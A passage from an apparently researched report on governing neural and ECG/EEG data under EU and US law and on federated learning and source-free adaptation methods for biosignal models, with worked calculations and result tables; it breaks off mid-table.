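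For an October 2026 paper on governing neurodata, the OECD studied 16 neurotechnology firms in six countries. According to LaCasse, in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, the firms generally sorted their data into four categories: physiological data, non-physiological data, inferred data (such as a guess at someone's emotions) and ancillary data (such as device metadata). None of these obviously covers the model updates sent in federated learning or the trained models sent in source-free adaptation, so a company that keeps its records this way could overlook both.

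### When European law treats an item as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the organisation, or anyone else, is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost of those means, the time they take and the available technology. Anonymous data falls outside the regulation. Article 9 gives health data extra protection by forbidding its use unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care or research with legal safeguards.

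An EEG from an epilepsy clinic is clearly health data. Data from a meditation headband is less obviously so, but the EU Court of Justice reads the category broadly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines were health data even when no prescription was needed, because the orders allow conclusions about the customer's health. The same reasoning would cover many consumer biosignals.

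Hospitals often replace names with codes and keep the key, which the GDPR calls pseudonymisation. The EU's Court of Justice considered such a case in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that winds up failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that the Board had not told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their comments.

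The Court held that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. The comments remained personal data for the Board, which had the key. For Deloitte, the answer depended on whether it could reasonably identify the writers. But the Board's duty to tell people who would receive their data applied when it collected the comments, and from the Board's own point of view, so it could not rely on Deloitte's ignorance. (The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which uses the same definition of personal data as the GDPR.)

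Under this ruling, a hospital that sends coded EEG to a partner must tell patients about the partner, even if the partner can't identify them. The partner may also be able to identify patients without the key, because the waveform itself can reveal whose recording it is. A headband company, for example, might hold named recordings of some of the same people and could match them to the coded ones. A university group with no other EEG would find this much harder, so the same file could be personal data for the company and anonymous for the university. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to write a similar rule into the GDPR, so anyone relying on the definition of personal data should check its current wording.

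The main guidance on trained models is Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities. The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, there must be an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Both assessments must take into account all the means reasonably likely to be used.

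Regulators are to judge this case by case, using the developer's documents. These should cover the choice of training data, any privacy methods used in training, and tests against known attacks, including membership inference and reconstruction. The judgment also depends on who can access the model, since a model on the open internet needs stronger protection against attacks than a model used by a few employees.

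The standard applies to every person in the training data, so a membership test that reliably exposes even a few patients would count against the model, whatever the test's average accuracy. If the four hospitals in the earlier example cannot show that their seizure detector meets the standard, they should treat sending it to the fifth clinic as sharing patients' data, which requires a legal basis and notice to patients. The clinic should also check whether the hospitals trained the model lawfully, because the Board expects this of organisations that deploy someone else's model. The opinion does not cover the special rules for health data in Article 9, which is a large gap for this field.

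It covers finished models, but an update deserves at least as much suspicion, because it reflects fewer people's data and the server operator can tell which hospital sent it. A team that wants to call its updates anonymous should put them through the same two tests, with the server operator as the attacker.

### US medical privacy and the state laws on neural data

In the United States, the privacy rule under HIPAA, the 1996 health insurance law, covers health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the contractors who handle data for them. An ECG filed under a patient's name is protected health information. The claim reported earlier that ECGs are not protected holds only after the hospital has de-identified them. The rule usually doesn't cover a company that sells headbands directly to consumers.

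A hospital can de-identify a recording in two ways. Under the first, "safe harbor", it removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and device serial numbers, and must have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify the patient. The list includes biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voiceprints, and any other unique characteristic. It does not mention ECG or EEG, so it is debatable whether the list covers waveforms. Under the health department's guidance, knowing about re-identification studies does not by itself count as actual knowledge. A hospital that knows about the studies in the previous section could therefore still release its ECGs under safe harbor.

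Expert determination, the other route to de-identification under HIPAA, suits biosignals better. A person with statistical expertise must determine and document that the risk of an expected recipient identifying someone is very small. For ECG or EEG, that expert would have to consider whether a recording could be matched to an identified recording of the same person. The HIPAA rule has no separate test for trained models.

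Other laws govern consumer devices. Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive handling of neural data, and that its rule on reporting health-data breaches probably also applies. But the commission works case by case, so companies get little advance guidance.

Several states have filled part of the gap. According to *On the Same Wavelength* (Browning, 2025), Colorado was the first to add neural data to the sensitive data covered by its privacy act. California followed, and by October 2025 *Neurotech Laws and Legislation Update* (Mathews, 2025) counted four states, including Connecticut and Montana. The duties it lists include consent or a right to opt out, limits on what the data may be used for, deletion rights and contracts with service providers.

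State laws on neural data differ in what they cover and what they require. Colorado and California cover signals from both the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) and the peripheral nerves, while Connecticut covers only the central system. Colorado's definition is limited to data used, or intended to be used, for identification, so a company training a sleep model could argue that its data falls outside the definition. California excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, such as a mental state guessed from heart rate. Colorado requires consent before a company uses sensitive data, while California gives people a right to limit some uses, which protects only those who know to exercise it.

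In 2026, California lawmakers considered another bill, which would restrict how employers may use brain data. CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reported on 10 August that the bill had passed the Assembly, the lower house. It still needed to go through the Senate and the governor, so employers would need to check its final status to know whether it became law.

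### What the sleep headbands collected and what users were told

In November 2026, *Science* magazine and the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network reported that consumer neurotechnology companies had built up tens of millions of hours of EEG. Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* recounts that several were training "brain foundation models" on it. These are foundation encoders, which learn general patterns from large amounts of unlabelled signal.

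Interaxon, the Canadian maker of the Muse headband, which records EEG and other bodily signals to produce a sleep report, trained a model on about 50,000 hours of customers' EEG. According to *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI* (Bradbury, 2026), the company removed names and email addresses first, but its privacy policy did not mention the training. When *Science* asked, the chief marketing officer, Nadia Kumentas, agreed that users should be explicitly informed. The company then changed the policy to say that it trains models on de-identified data.

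Muse publicized its brain model in a June 2025 press release, more than a year before its privacy policy mentioned the model. The release advertised over a billion minutes of EEG from more than 16 million sessions and said this data "underpins" the model. A billion minutes is nearly 17 million hours, and 50,000 hours is about 0.3% of that, so either the company trained on a small selection or the release used "underpins" loosely.

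Emotiv, an EEG headset maker in San Francisco, also used customers' recordings to train what it calls a Large Brain Model. After the investigation, it changed its policy to require people to opt in before it trains on their de-identified neural data, according to *同意看睡眠報告不等於授權腦波 穿戴裝置蒐集數千萬小時隱私訓練AI* (許, 2026). This is a stronger response than Interaxon's notice, which leaves people in the training set by default.

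EMOTIV's older *Privacy Policy*, as it stood in July 2025, had a more basic flaw because it listed EEG among "other types of non-identifiable information". The matching tests in the previous section show that nobody can assume this about EEG in general. It is uncertain how wrong the assumption is for a headband. Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026) points out that Muse devices have fewer electrodes than clinical systems, so results from clinical EEG may not carry over. A company with thousands of repeat sessions per week could run the test itself, and should do so before it calls the data non-identifiable.

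Bradbury reports that *Science* reviewed 57 companies that collect brain data and found that only six explicitly ruled out selling it. More than two-thirds would allow its transfer to a new owner in a takeover. Eleven had a privacy policy that covered only visitors to their website, and four had no privacy policy.

Under the GDPR, consent has to be specific to a purpose, so a person who agrees to the use of their data for a sleep report has not agreed to its use for training a model. People can also withdraw consent. If they do, the company can delete a stored recording, but removing one person's influence from a trained model is, in Bradbury's words, "extremely difficult", and nobody can recall copies of the model that have already gone to other sites. The company should therefore ask for consent to training before it begins, and people who refuse should still get their sleep reports.

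Even with a well-designed consent form, a user who agrees to share EEG for sleep research in 2026 cannot know what a model will be able to infer from it in 2030. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026) discusses UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology, which stresses informed consent but is not enforceable. It warns that consent may fall short where a device makes probabilistic guesses about mental states that people do not fully understand.

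### Should neural data have rules of its own?

Supporters of special rules compare neural data to genetic data. *Integrating Mental Privacy within Data Protection Laws* (2024) argues that ordinary privacy law often protects mental privacy too loosely, and that legislatures should write rules for neural data as they did for genetic data. Jared Genser, outside counsel to the Neurorights Foundation, told a panel on the OECD paper that the law should treat neural data, and inferences from it, as sensitive from the start. Such a rule is attractive in practice because it applies as soon as the data is collected, before anyone has to prove misuse.

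The legal scholar Daniel Solove thinks laws protecting neural data are needed but will not do what their supporters hope. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) objects that many definitions of neural data leave out the peripheral nervous system, and that much about a person's mind can be learned from data that is not neural. In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, Solove (2026) extends the argument to sensitive data in general and sees no easy solution. If AI can infer sensitive facts from ordinary data, a privacy notice cannot list everything a company will learn, and deciding which data is sensitive becomes "nearly impossible".

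José Muñoz, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants the law to follow use. In The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026), Muñoz argues that this would protect people without freezing basic research, which now faces definitions that change from state to state. Muñoz's example is a 2023 ruling by Chile's Supreme Court against Emotiv. Guido Girardi, a former senator, had bought a headset and chosen the free licence, which gave no access to the recordings. The company kept them in its cloud and could share them for purposes Girardi had never specifically approved. (Muñoz contributed to a brief on Girardi's side.)

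Biosignals strongly support Solove and Muñoz's argument about definitions. A headband may record both EEG and pulse on the same night, but a neural-data law could cover only the EEG. EBRAINS's *Mind Your Mind Guide* (2026) notes that UNESCO classes heart-rate monitoring as "indirect neural data", a category that most of these statutes lack. Yet the best evidence of re-identification in large groups comes from ECG, so a hospital that protected only its EEG would not address the better-tested risk.

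Rules based on use also have a weakness, because outsiders rarely see how the data are used. Interaxon's customers could not have objected to the training, because the policy did not mention it. Giving neural data special status does not fix this by itself, since California's law had been in force for almost two years when *Science* asked its questions. Under either approach, it would help to require companies to record each use and show the record to a regulator.

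Genser pointed out that the 16 firms in the OECD study reported dealing with medical-device regulators, but almost none had dealt with a data protection authority. Working with one may therefore require a change of habit. The British data protection regulator plans to consult on guidance on neurodata in early 2027.

The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, thinks a debate about data alone is too narrow and asks governments to examine the whole infrastructure of devices, data pipelines, models, cloud services and business practices. Its statement of 8 September 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, concedes that many of the capabilities it worries about are unevenly developed. The group still identifies a gap in an item-by-item inventory, because a company might receive embeddings from one product and logs from another, each harmless enough to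 approve, and learn far more by joining them. The inventory should therefore record what each recipient already holds.

The OECD's recommendations are more administrative, and one applies directly to federated learning. LaCasse reports that the OECD wants countries to clarify who is the "controller", which decides why and how data is used, and who is a "processor", which acts on instructions. This is usually easy with one hospital and a cloud supplier. But when four hospitals work with a server operator that chooses the model, the number of rounds and who receives the result, all five may be controllers. Before any hospital sends its first update, they should agree in writing which of them will handle patients' requests to see or delete their data.

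## Training across users and hospitals without pooling recordings

Most federated systems for biosignals use federated averaging (McMahan et al., 2017) or a variant of it. The method works well when all clients hold similar data, but recordings from different people and hospitals often differ greatly. Much of the research therefore modifies the method to handle these differences, and the modifications vary in how much information they reveal to the server.

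### One round of federated averaging

In each round, the server sends out the current model, each client trains it on its own data, and the server averages the parameters that come back, giving more weight to clients with more data. If client $k$ has $n_k$ examples and returns the parameters $w_k$, the new model is

$$w_{\text{new}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\, w_k , \qquad N = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k .$$

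Take a single parameter and three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 patients. Local training raises the parameter by 0.9 at the first hospital, 0.5 at the second and 0.2 at the third. The weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the server raises the parameter by

$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.36 .$$

An unweighted average would give 0.53. Averaging the changes gives the same result as averaging the parameters, because every hospital started from the same value. A real model needs this calculation for every parameter, and even the small seizure-prediction network that Baykara and colleagues use has 330,242 of them.

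The server has each hospital's own change and patient count as well as the 0.36. To hide the separate changes, the hospitals would need secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the changes.

How long each client trains before reporting back affects both accuracy and privacy. Suppose every client takes a single step, using all its data. Let $F_k$ be the model's average error on client $k$'s data and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The client returns $w - \eta \nabla F_k(w)$, and the server's average is

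$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\bigl(w - \eta \nabla F_k(w)\bigr) = w - \eta \nabla F(w) ,$$

where $F$ is the average error over everyone's data. This is exactly the step that a computer holding all the recordings would have taken. But the server also knows $w$ and $\eta$, so it can work out the exact gradient for any one client, which is the usual starting point for gradient inversion.

Sending an update after every training step would take a huge number of rounds, so clients usually make at least one full pass over their data (an epoch), in many small steps, before sending one. The server then receives only the total of those steps, which makes reconstruction harder but doesn't rule it out. In *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, eight German university hospitals trained a model for heart CT scans in 20 rounds of ten epochs each.

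### Hospitals and wearables as clients

| | A few hospitals | Thousands of wearables |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Usually every hospital, in every round | A selection of the devices available in that round |
| Data each client holds | Recordings of many patients, often with diagnoses | One person's recordings, mostly without labels |
| What one update represents | The combined effect of many patients | One person |
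| What the server sees over time | A long series of updates from each hospital | Fewer updates from each account, all about its owner |

Agrawal, Kalmady and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning and Differential Privacy Techniques on Multi-hospital Population-scale Electrocardiogram Data*, treated seven hospitals in Alberta, Canada, as clients, each with between 28,266 and 487,042 ECGs. Each update draws on so many patients that one person usually has little effect on it, but a patient with a rare rhythm could still account for much of the change in some parameters.

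Wearables are harder to train on because watches go offline and few people label their own heartbeat data. Kapsecker and Jonas (2025), in *Cross-device federated unsupervised learning for the detection of anomalies*, therefore used a model that learns without labels to look for abnormal beats in single-lead ECGs from a public collection of mobile recordings. *Privacy-Preserving ECG-HRV Emotion Classification for Mood Swing Detection using Federated Learning* (2026) comes closer to real use by running the training on physical low-power devices.

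Federated EEG experiments often combine the two situations. Each client is one person, as with wearables, but there are only about ten clients, the laboratory has labelled every trial and no device runs out of power. In SAFE, the brain-computer interface system mentioned earlier, the server picks about half the clients in each of 100 rounds, so each person sends around 50 updates, all computed from their own EEG. A company with a million headbands might receive only a few updates from each.

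### When clients pull the model in different directions

Federated averaging can miss the value that pooled training would find if hospitals train too long between rounds. Suppose two equally large hospitals train one parameter $w$, and the error is $w^2/2$ at the first hospital and $2(w-1)^2$ at the second. The best value is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Training on pooled data would give 0.8, which is closer to 1 because the error grows faster at the second hospital as $w$ moves away from its best value. Federated averaging with one small step per round also ends at 0.8. But if each hospital trains until it reaches its own best value, the server averages 0 and 1 to get 0.5, and more rounds won't change that.

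When hospitals' data differ, the models they train locally can diverge, which researchers call client drift. *FedCVD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) traces this drift mainly to differences in labels. In its ECG data, two of the four institutions have no recordings labelled with premature atrial beats, so local training there can't teach the model to recognise them.

Unequal amounts of data can make the problem worse. Baykara and colleagues treated four datasets as hospitals and weighted the average by number of windows. One of the datasets, CHB-MIT, has 22 of the 129 patients but 77% of the windows, partly because its windows overlap by as much as 95%. Helsinki has 79 patients but 6% of the windows. As a result, the 22 CHB-MIT patients dominated the shared model.

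| Training method | CHB-MIT (children and young adults) | Helsinki (newborns) | Siena (adults) | NCH (sleep studies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 89.0% | 50.8% | 58.9% | 50.6% |
| Unweighted average | 82.6% | 53.8% | 68.5% | 55.4% |
| Equal samples | 81.5% | 81.7% | 76.6% | 68.7% |
| Pooled recordings | 82.7% | 91.9% | 75.8% | 66.4% |

For newborns and the sleep-study patients, the weighted model did no better than guessing, which gives about 50% accuracy. Its 80.8% accuracy on all test windows combined does not show this.

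Giving the four hospitals equal weight helped little, probably because CHB-MIT still took about 14 times as many training steps per round as Helsinki, so its parameters had moved much further by the time the server averaged them. Baykara and colleagues had more success with what they call random subset aggregation, which also equalises the steps by having each hospital train on a fresh random sample of 10,000 windows. This was the best of five sample sizes compared on the test data, but 5,000 and 20,000 also gave average accuracies of about 75% across the four sites, against 62% for the weighted method. As explained earlier, the overlapping windows may inflate all these accuracies, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the accuracies themselves.

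With equal samples, the server still receives every hospital's whole model in each round, but it no longer needs to know how much data each one has. Other ways of weighting the updates may require hospitals to disclose more. *Label-Aware Federated Learning Improves ECG Classification in Heterogeneous Hospital Settings* (Dege and Hoog Antink) weighted updates by each site's label statistics and improved the F1 score, averaged over diagnoses, by about 8% compared with federated averaging. If the server calculates these weights, each hospital must tell it how common each diagnosis is among its patients.

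General-purpose corrections for drift have performed poorly on EEG. FedProx penalises a client for moving far from the server's model. SCAFFOLD estimates each client's drift and corrects for it, but the client must disclose a second set of numbers as large as the model. *Federated Motor Imagery Classification for Privacy-Preserving Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jia, Meng and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on three datasets of imagined movement. With the small network EEGNet, both did worse than plain federated averaging on all three datasets.

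### Aligning signals on the device

In the same study, using Euclidean alignment (described in the first section) to correct each person's trials before training worked much better. For plain federated averaging with EEGNet, it raised accuracy on new people from 55.5% to 72.8% in a two-choice dataset of 14 people, and from 60.4% to 72.1% in another of 12 people. The gain was smaller in a four-choice dataset of nine people, from 41.1% to 45.3%.

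Alignment also requires no disclosure, as long as the covariance matrix stays on the device. Baykara and colleagues instead rescale every hospital's signals by a common mean and standard deviation, which require a contribution from each hospital. They mask the contributions with random values that cancel in the sum, so the server can recover only the totals.

### Keeping normalisation local: from FedBN to SAFE

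Alignment only corrects the signal that enters the network. The features computed inside it can still differ from person to person. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature $x$ as

$$y = \gamma\, \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta .$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and training adjusts the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$. Federated learning averages all four values across clients, so the correction applied to each person's signals is not tailored to any individual.

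*FedBN* (2021) addresses this by leaving the normalisation layers out of the exchange. Each client keeps its own, and the server receives only the rest of the model. This suits the people who took part in training, but a new person has no such layers, and the server has no complete model to offer them.

Jia and colleagues solved this in a system called FedBS. Clients upload the whole model, including the normalisation layers. The server averages everything but leaves those layers out when it sends the model back, so each client keeps its own layers and the server has a complete model for new people. The network also recalculates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from each small batch of trials, in both training and use, so a new person's signals are corrected using that person's own data.

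FedBS also changes how clients train. Before each step, a client shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the error, then uses the gradient at that point for the step. This favours solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights, such as those from averaging.

With alignment, FedBS beat the next-best federated method by an average of 3.1 percentage points and training on pooled data by 2.0, across three datasets and three networks. The lead over pooled training was clearest with EEGNet, but it was not clearly distinguishable from chance with ShallowConvNet.

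The paper describes the normalisation layers in FedBS as private during training, but they are private only from other clients, because the server receives them in every upload.

SAFE, which Jia and colleagues built on FedBS, closes part of this gap. It works as follows.

1. Each client aligns its own EEG.
2. The server picks half the clients at random and sends them the shared parameters, without normalisation layers.
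3. Each chosen client inserts its own normalisation layers and trains for two epochs. It adds a small disturbance to every batch, calculated to cause errors, and normalises the disturbed batch by its own mean and standard deviation.
4. For each training step, the client also shifts the weights by about 1% in a harmful direction, computes the gradient there and then removes the shift.
5. The client takes the normalisation layers out again and uploads the rest, which the server averages by data size.

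After 100 rounds, the server also averages the clients' $\gamma$ and $\beta$ values to complete the model. It receives most of the model in every round, but $\gamma$ and $\beta$ presumably only once. It never needs $\mu$ and $\sigma$, because the new user's device calculates them.

Jia and colleagues tested SAFE on five EEG datasets against seven other federated methods and seven methods that pool the recordings. All the methods used EEGNet and alignment. In each test, the model trained without one person's data and then decoded that person's signals. The table gives balanced accuracy, which weights every class equally.

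| Task and participants | Guessing | Federated averaging | Best other federated method | Best pooled method | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six imagined movements, 10 people | 16.7% | 35.5% | 37.4% | 38.9% | 41.9% |
| Four imagined movements, 9 people | 25.0% | 43.2% | 47.8% | 51.2% | 53.5% |
| Two imagined movements, 14 people | 50.0% | 70.8% | 73.6% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| Response to a target, 10 people | 50.0% | 77.2% | 80.3% | 81.1% | 81.6% |
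| Response to a target, 8 people with ALS | 50.0% | 70.8% | 71.0% | 71.2% | 71.5% |

SAFE has the best average in every row. Its lead over the best pooled method is 3.0 points in the first row and under one point in the last three. Jia and colleagues stress that SAFE beats pooled training even though pooling gives up privacy. This advantage probably comes more from normalisation than from federation, since the pooled methods did not use local batch normalisation. On the six-movement dataset, adding only local batch normalisation to federated averaging gave 42.3%, slightly more than the complete SAFE system.

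Jia and colleagues argue in the FedBS paper that the technique depends on batches from a single person, which pooled training doesn't naturally provide. But a laboratory that pools recordings knows whose they are, and could also build single-person batches. Until someone compares FedBS with pooled training done this way, we can't conclude that keeping data apart improves decoding.

The pooled baseline's score also depends on how it is trained. The FedBS and SAFE papers both use the 14-person dataset, with the same network and alignment. Pooled training reached 73.8% in the FedBS paper and 77.5% in the SAFE paper, which used half as many epochs and larger batches. The federated method's lead over pooled training fell from 2.7 points to 0.6.

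Jia and colleagues call SAFE calibration-free because it needs no labelled data from the new user, but it needs several trials at once to calculate $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The tests of SAFE used batches of eight. For FedBS, accuracy stopped improving at a batch size of four. Eight five-second trials take 40 seconds, not counting the rests between them. In a seizure detector, a whole batch might come from one seizure. Normalising the batch by its own mean could then remove part of what makes the seizure recognisable, but neither paper tests this.

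The "secure" in SAFE's full title mostly refers to protection against attackers who tamper with the EEG to make the system misread it, rather than to privacy. The disturbances in steps 3 and 4 provide this protection. On the six-movement dataset, attackers with full access to the model reduced average accuracy to 10.3% for federated averaging and 27.8% for SAFE. The experiments did not test whether a server could learn about people from their updates, so SAFE's privacy claim rests only on its design.

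### ECGs divided by real institution

Many federated studies don't involve real hospitals. *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring* (2026), for example, simulates several institutions by dividing up PTB-XL, a public ECG collection. This is convenient, but the simulated hospitals share the collection's equipment and labelling rules.

Zhang and colleagues trained on ECGs from four sources, treating each as a separate client. Two were hospitals in Shandong and Shaoxing in China, and the others were PTB-XL from Germany and a collection from the southeastern United States. Training ran for 50 rounds of one epoch each. They also redistributed the same data among artificial clients, either at random or with deliberately uneven labels. The federated methods did significantly worse with the real division than with either artificial one, so tests on simulated hospitals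 probably overstate how well federated learning works.

The table gives F1 scores calculated over all diagnoses together. The first four columns show each model's score on one source's data, and the last shows its score on all four sources combined.

| Model | Shandong | Germany | Shaoxing | United States | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each source's own model | 85.8% | 76.8% | 88.1% | 72.3% | 44.7–64.3% |
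| Federated averaging | 69.0% | 50.3% | 77.6% | 66.3% | 67.9% |
| Ditto (personal models) | 82.8% | 74.8% | 86.5% | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Pooled recordings | 84.9% | 71.4% | 84.1% | 72.2% | 80.0% |

On the combined test, federated averaging beat every single-source model but scored 12 points below pooling. SCAFFOLD did slightly better here than on EEG, and its 70.1% was the best federated result. But a hospital in Shandong would have lost 17 points on its own patients by replacing its own model with the shared one.

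Agrawal and colleagues report a better result from seven hospitals in Alberta, where they trained a model to recognise ten heart and metabolic diseases from ECGs. They found that federated averaging performed comparably to pooling, and that hospitals with few ECGs could do better with the shared model than with one trained only on their own data. No patient appeared in both the development and test data. The result may differ from Zhang and colleagues' because the Alberta hospitals all belong to one provincial health system and recorded their ECGs on the same manufacturer's system. Their data probably vary much less than data from Zhang and colleagues' four sources on three continents.

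Small hospitals also gained most in a study that did not use biosignals. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, compared federated and local models at 21 Brazilian hospitals and found that the substantial gains were at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. A large hospital that joins a federation may therefore mostly benefit other hospitals, while its own patients bear some of the privacy risk.

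Both ECG studies divided their data by the institution it came from, but the researchers had all the data and ran the federation themselves. A live federation also has to deal with firewalls, incompatible file formats and sites that drop out. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study that trained across three American institutions and one in Japan to detect hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. The American Heart Association's *Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy Federated Learning Implementation Platform* is a registered study that aims to build and test a federated model for the same disease, using ECGs and heart ultrasound.

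### Sharing only part of the model

Ditto, the third model in the table, recovers most of what the Shandong hospital would have lost. Each client helps train the shared model and also trains a personal one, with a penalty that keeps the two similar. Three of the four sources still had slightly higher F1 scores when they trained alone, but those scores mostly reflect common diagnoses. On mean average precision, which gives rare diagnoses the same weight as common ones, Ditto beat the local models at all four sources, for example by 63.1% to 58.1% in Shandong. This makes sense, because a single hospital is most likely to lack enough examples of rare diagnoses.

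Personal models don't necessarily reduce what the server receives. In Ditto, the personal model stays at the hospital, but the hospital still uploads a full update of the shared one. The same is true of the seizure detector by Sysoykova and colleagues, in which each simulated hospital mixes the shared parameters into its own model instead of overwriting it.

To withhold information from the server, clients have to keep part of the model local. They can share the lower layers, which turn the signal into features, while each keeps its own output layer, which turns the features into a diagnosis. The server then never receives the part of the update most directly tied to the labels. This also lets hospitals with different lists of diagnoses train together. According to the FedBS paper, Liu and colleagues split a classifier into local and global parts to combine different EEG datasets.

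However, the shared layers process the raw signal, so their updates may still reveal something about it. A new clinic also receives a model without an output layer and needs its own labelled recordings to train one. The fifth clinic in the earlier example has only unlabelled EEG from its patient, so a complete model would be much more useful to it.

### What federation removes

Federated learning removes the central store of recordings. Someone who breaks into the server finds models and updates instead of years of EEG, and a company that buys the server's operator doesn't get the recordings. A hospital that leaves the federation keeps its data, although the model retains what it has already learned from them.

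This is a real gain, but it doesn't guarantee anything about what the updates reveal, and neither does ordinary network security. The eight German hospitals encrypted their connections, required passwords and accepted only approved network addresses. These measures keep outsiders out, but they don't protect the updates from the operator of the server at Heidelberg University.

The server's operator may not be neutral. In one arrangement described in *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring*, the participant that holds the patients' outcomes also runs the server. The system encrypts the updates because its designers expect an honest-but-curious server to learn from them otherwise, but this encryption does not limit what the finished model reveals.

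## Adapting a trained model to a new user without the original data

The fifth clinic in the earlier example has the finished seizure detector and a new patient's unlabelled EEG, but none of the four hospitals' recordings. Source-free adaptation is meant for this situation. The clinic runs the detector on the patient's EEG and retrains part of the detector, usually using its own predictions in place of labels.

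A model retrained on its own predictions can become more confident in its mistakes. Much of the research on these methods aims to prevent this.

### SHOT: confident but varied predictions

Many later methods build on source hypothesis transfer (SHOT), which Liang, Hu and Feng (2020) presented in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*. They designed it for photographs, but it can be applied to any classifier with an encoder and an output layer. The encoder turns the input into an embedding, and the output layer turns the embedding into a probability for each class.

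The recipient freezes the output layer and retrains the encoder. The frozen layer reflects where each class lay among the source data's embeddings, so training moves the new user's embeddings towards the same locations. The recipient therefore needs the complete model.

With no labels, SHOT needs another way to score the predictions. It uses entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

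$$H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k .$$

With two classes, entropy is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 for an even split. For $n$ windows of signal with predictions $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and average prediction $\bar{p}$, SHOT minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i) \; - \; H(\bar{p}) .$$

The first term is small when each prediction is confident. The second lowers the loss when the predictions vary across windows, because their average is then close to even.

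The predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) each have an entropy of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469. The table shows the loss calculation for three pairs of predictions.

| Two predictions | Mean entropy | Entropy of the average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.469 | 1.000 | −0.531 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

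Identical predictions always give a loss of 0, because their average equals each one. Confidently putting every window in one class therefore doesn't reduce the loss. Without the variety term, that would be the easiest way to reduce it. On pictures of 65 everyday objects, Liang and colleagues found that the confidence term alone lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 55.5%. Adding the variety term raised it to 70.5%.

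The loss still can't tell right from wrong. If the model swapped the two classes in the table's first row, the loss would be the same. SHOT tries to limit such errors with pseudo-labels, which are provisional labels based on how the target's own data cluster. If $z_i$ is the embedding of window $i$ and $p_{ik}$ its probability of belonging to class $k$, the centre of that class is the weighted average

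$$c_k = \frac{\sum_i p_{ik}\, z_i}{\sum_i p_{ik}} .$$

Each window takes the label of the nearest centre. SHOT then recomputes the centres from these labels, assigns the labels again and trains the encoder to predict them. A window that the model rates as 55% likely to be "left hand" can get the label "right hand" if it lies among the right-hand windows. On the same pictures, this raised accuracy to 71.8%, compared with 67.6% for the best earlier method that kept the source images.

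### T-TIME: adapting one trial at a time

SHOT needs a batch of target data before it can start adapting, but someone steering a wheelchair by imagining movements needs a prediction after every trial. *T-TIME* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the model while the person uses it. For each new trial, the system does the following:

1. It adds the trial to a running estimate of the person's mean covariance and uses the result for Euclidean alignment.
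2. Five small networks, which differ only in their random starting points, classify the trial. A weighted vote gives the answer, and the wheelchair can act on it.
3. Each network then updates all its weights, using the latest eight trials and a loss like SHOT's.

Until eight trials have arrived, the networks don't change.

T-TIME also adjusts the variety term, because eight trials in a row may well contain more of one class. Suppose the average prediction over the last eight trials is (0.75, 0.25), with six confident predictions of "left" and two of "right". T-TIME divides each class's average by its number of confident predictions plus a small constant, here 4. That gives 0.75/10 and 0.25/6, which rescale to about (0.64, 0.36). These values are much closer to balanced, so the variety term puts less pressure on the networks to label some of the left-hand trials "right".

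Li and colleagues tested T-TIME on three public datasets of people imagining two movements, each time treating one person as the new user. The table gives the average accuracy. All the methods used alignment.

| Method | 9 people | 14 people | 12 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 73.5% | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| SHOT | 74.9% | 73.2% | 74.8% |
| SHOT without pseudo-labels | 77.2% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
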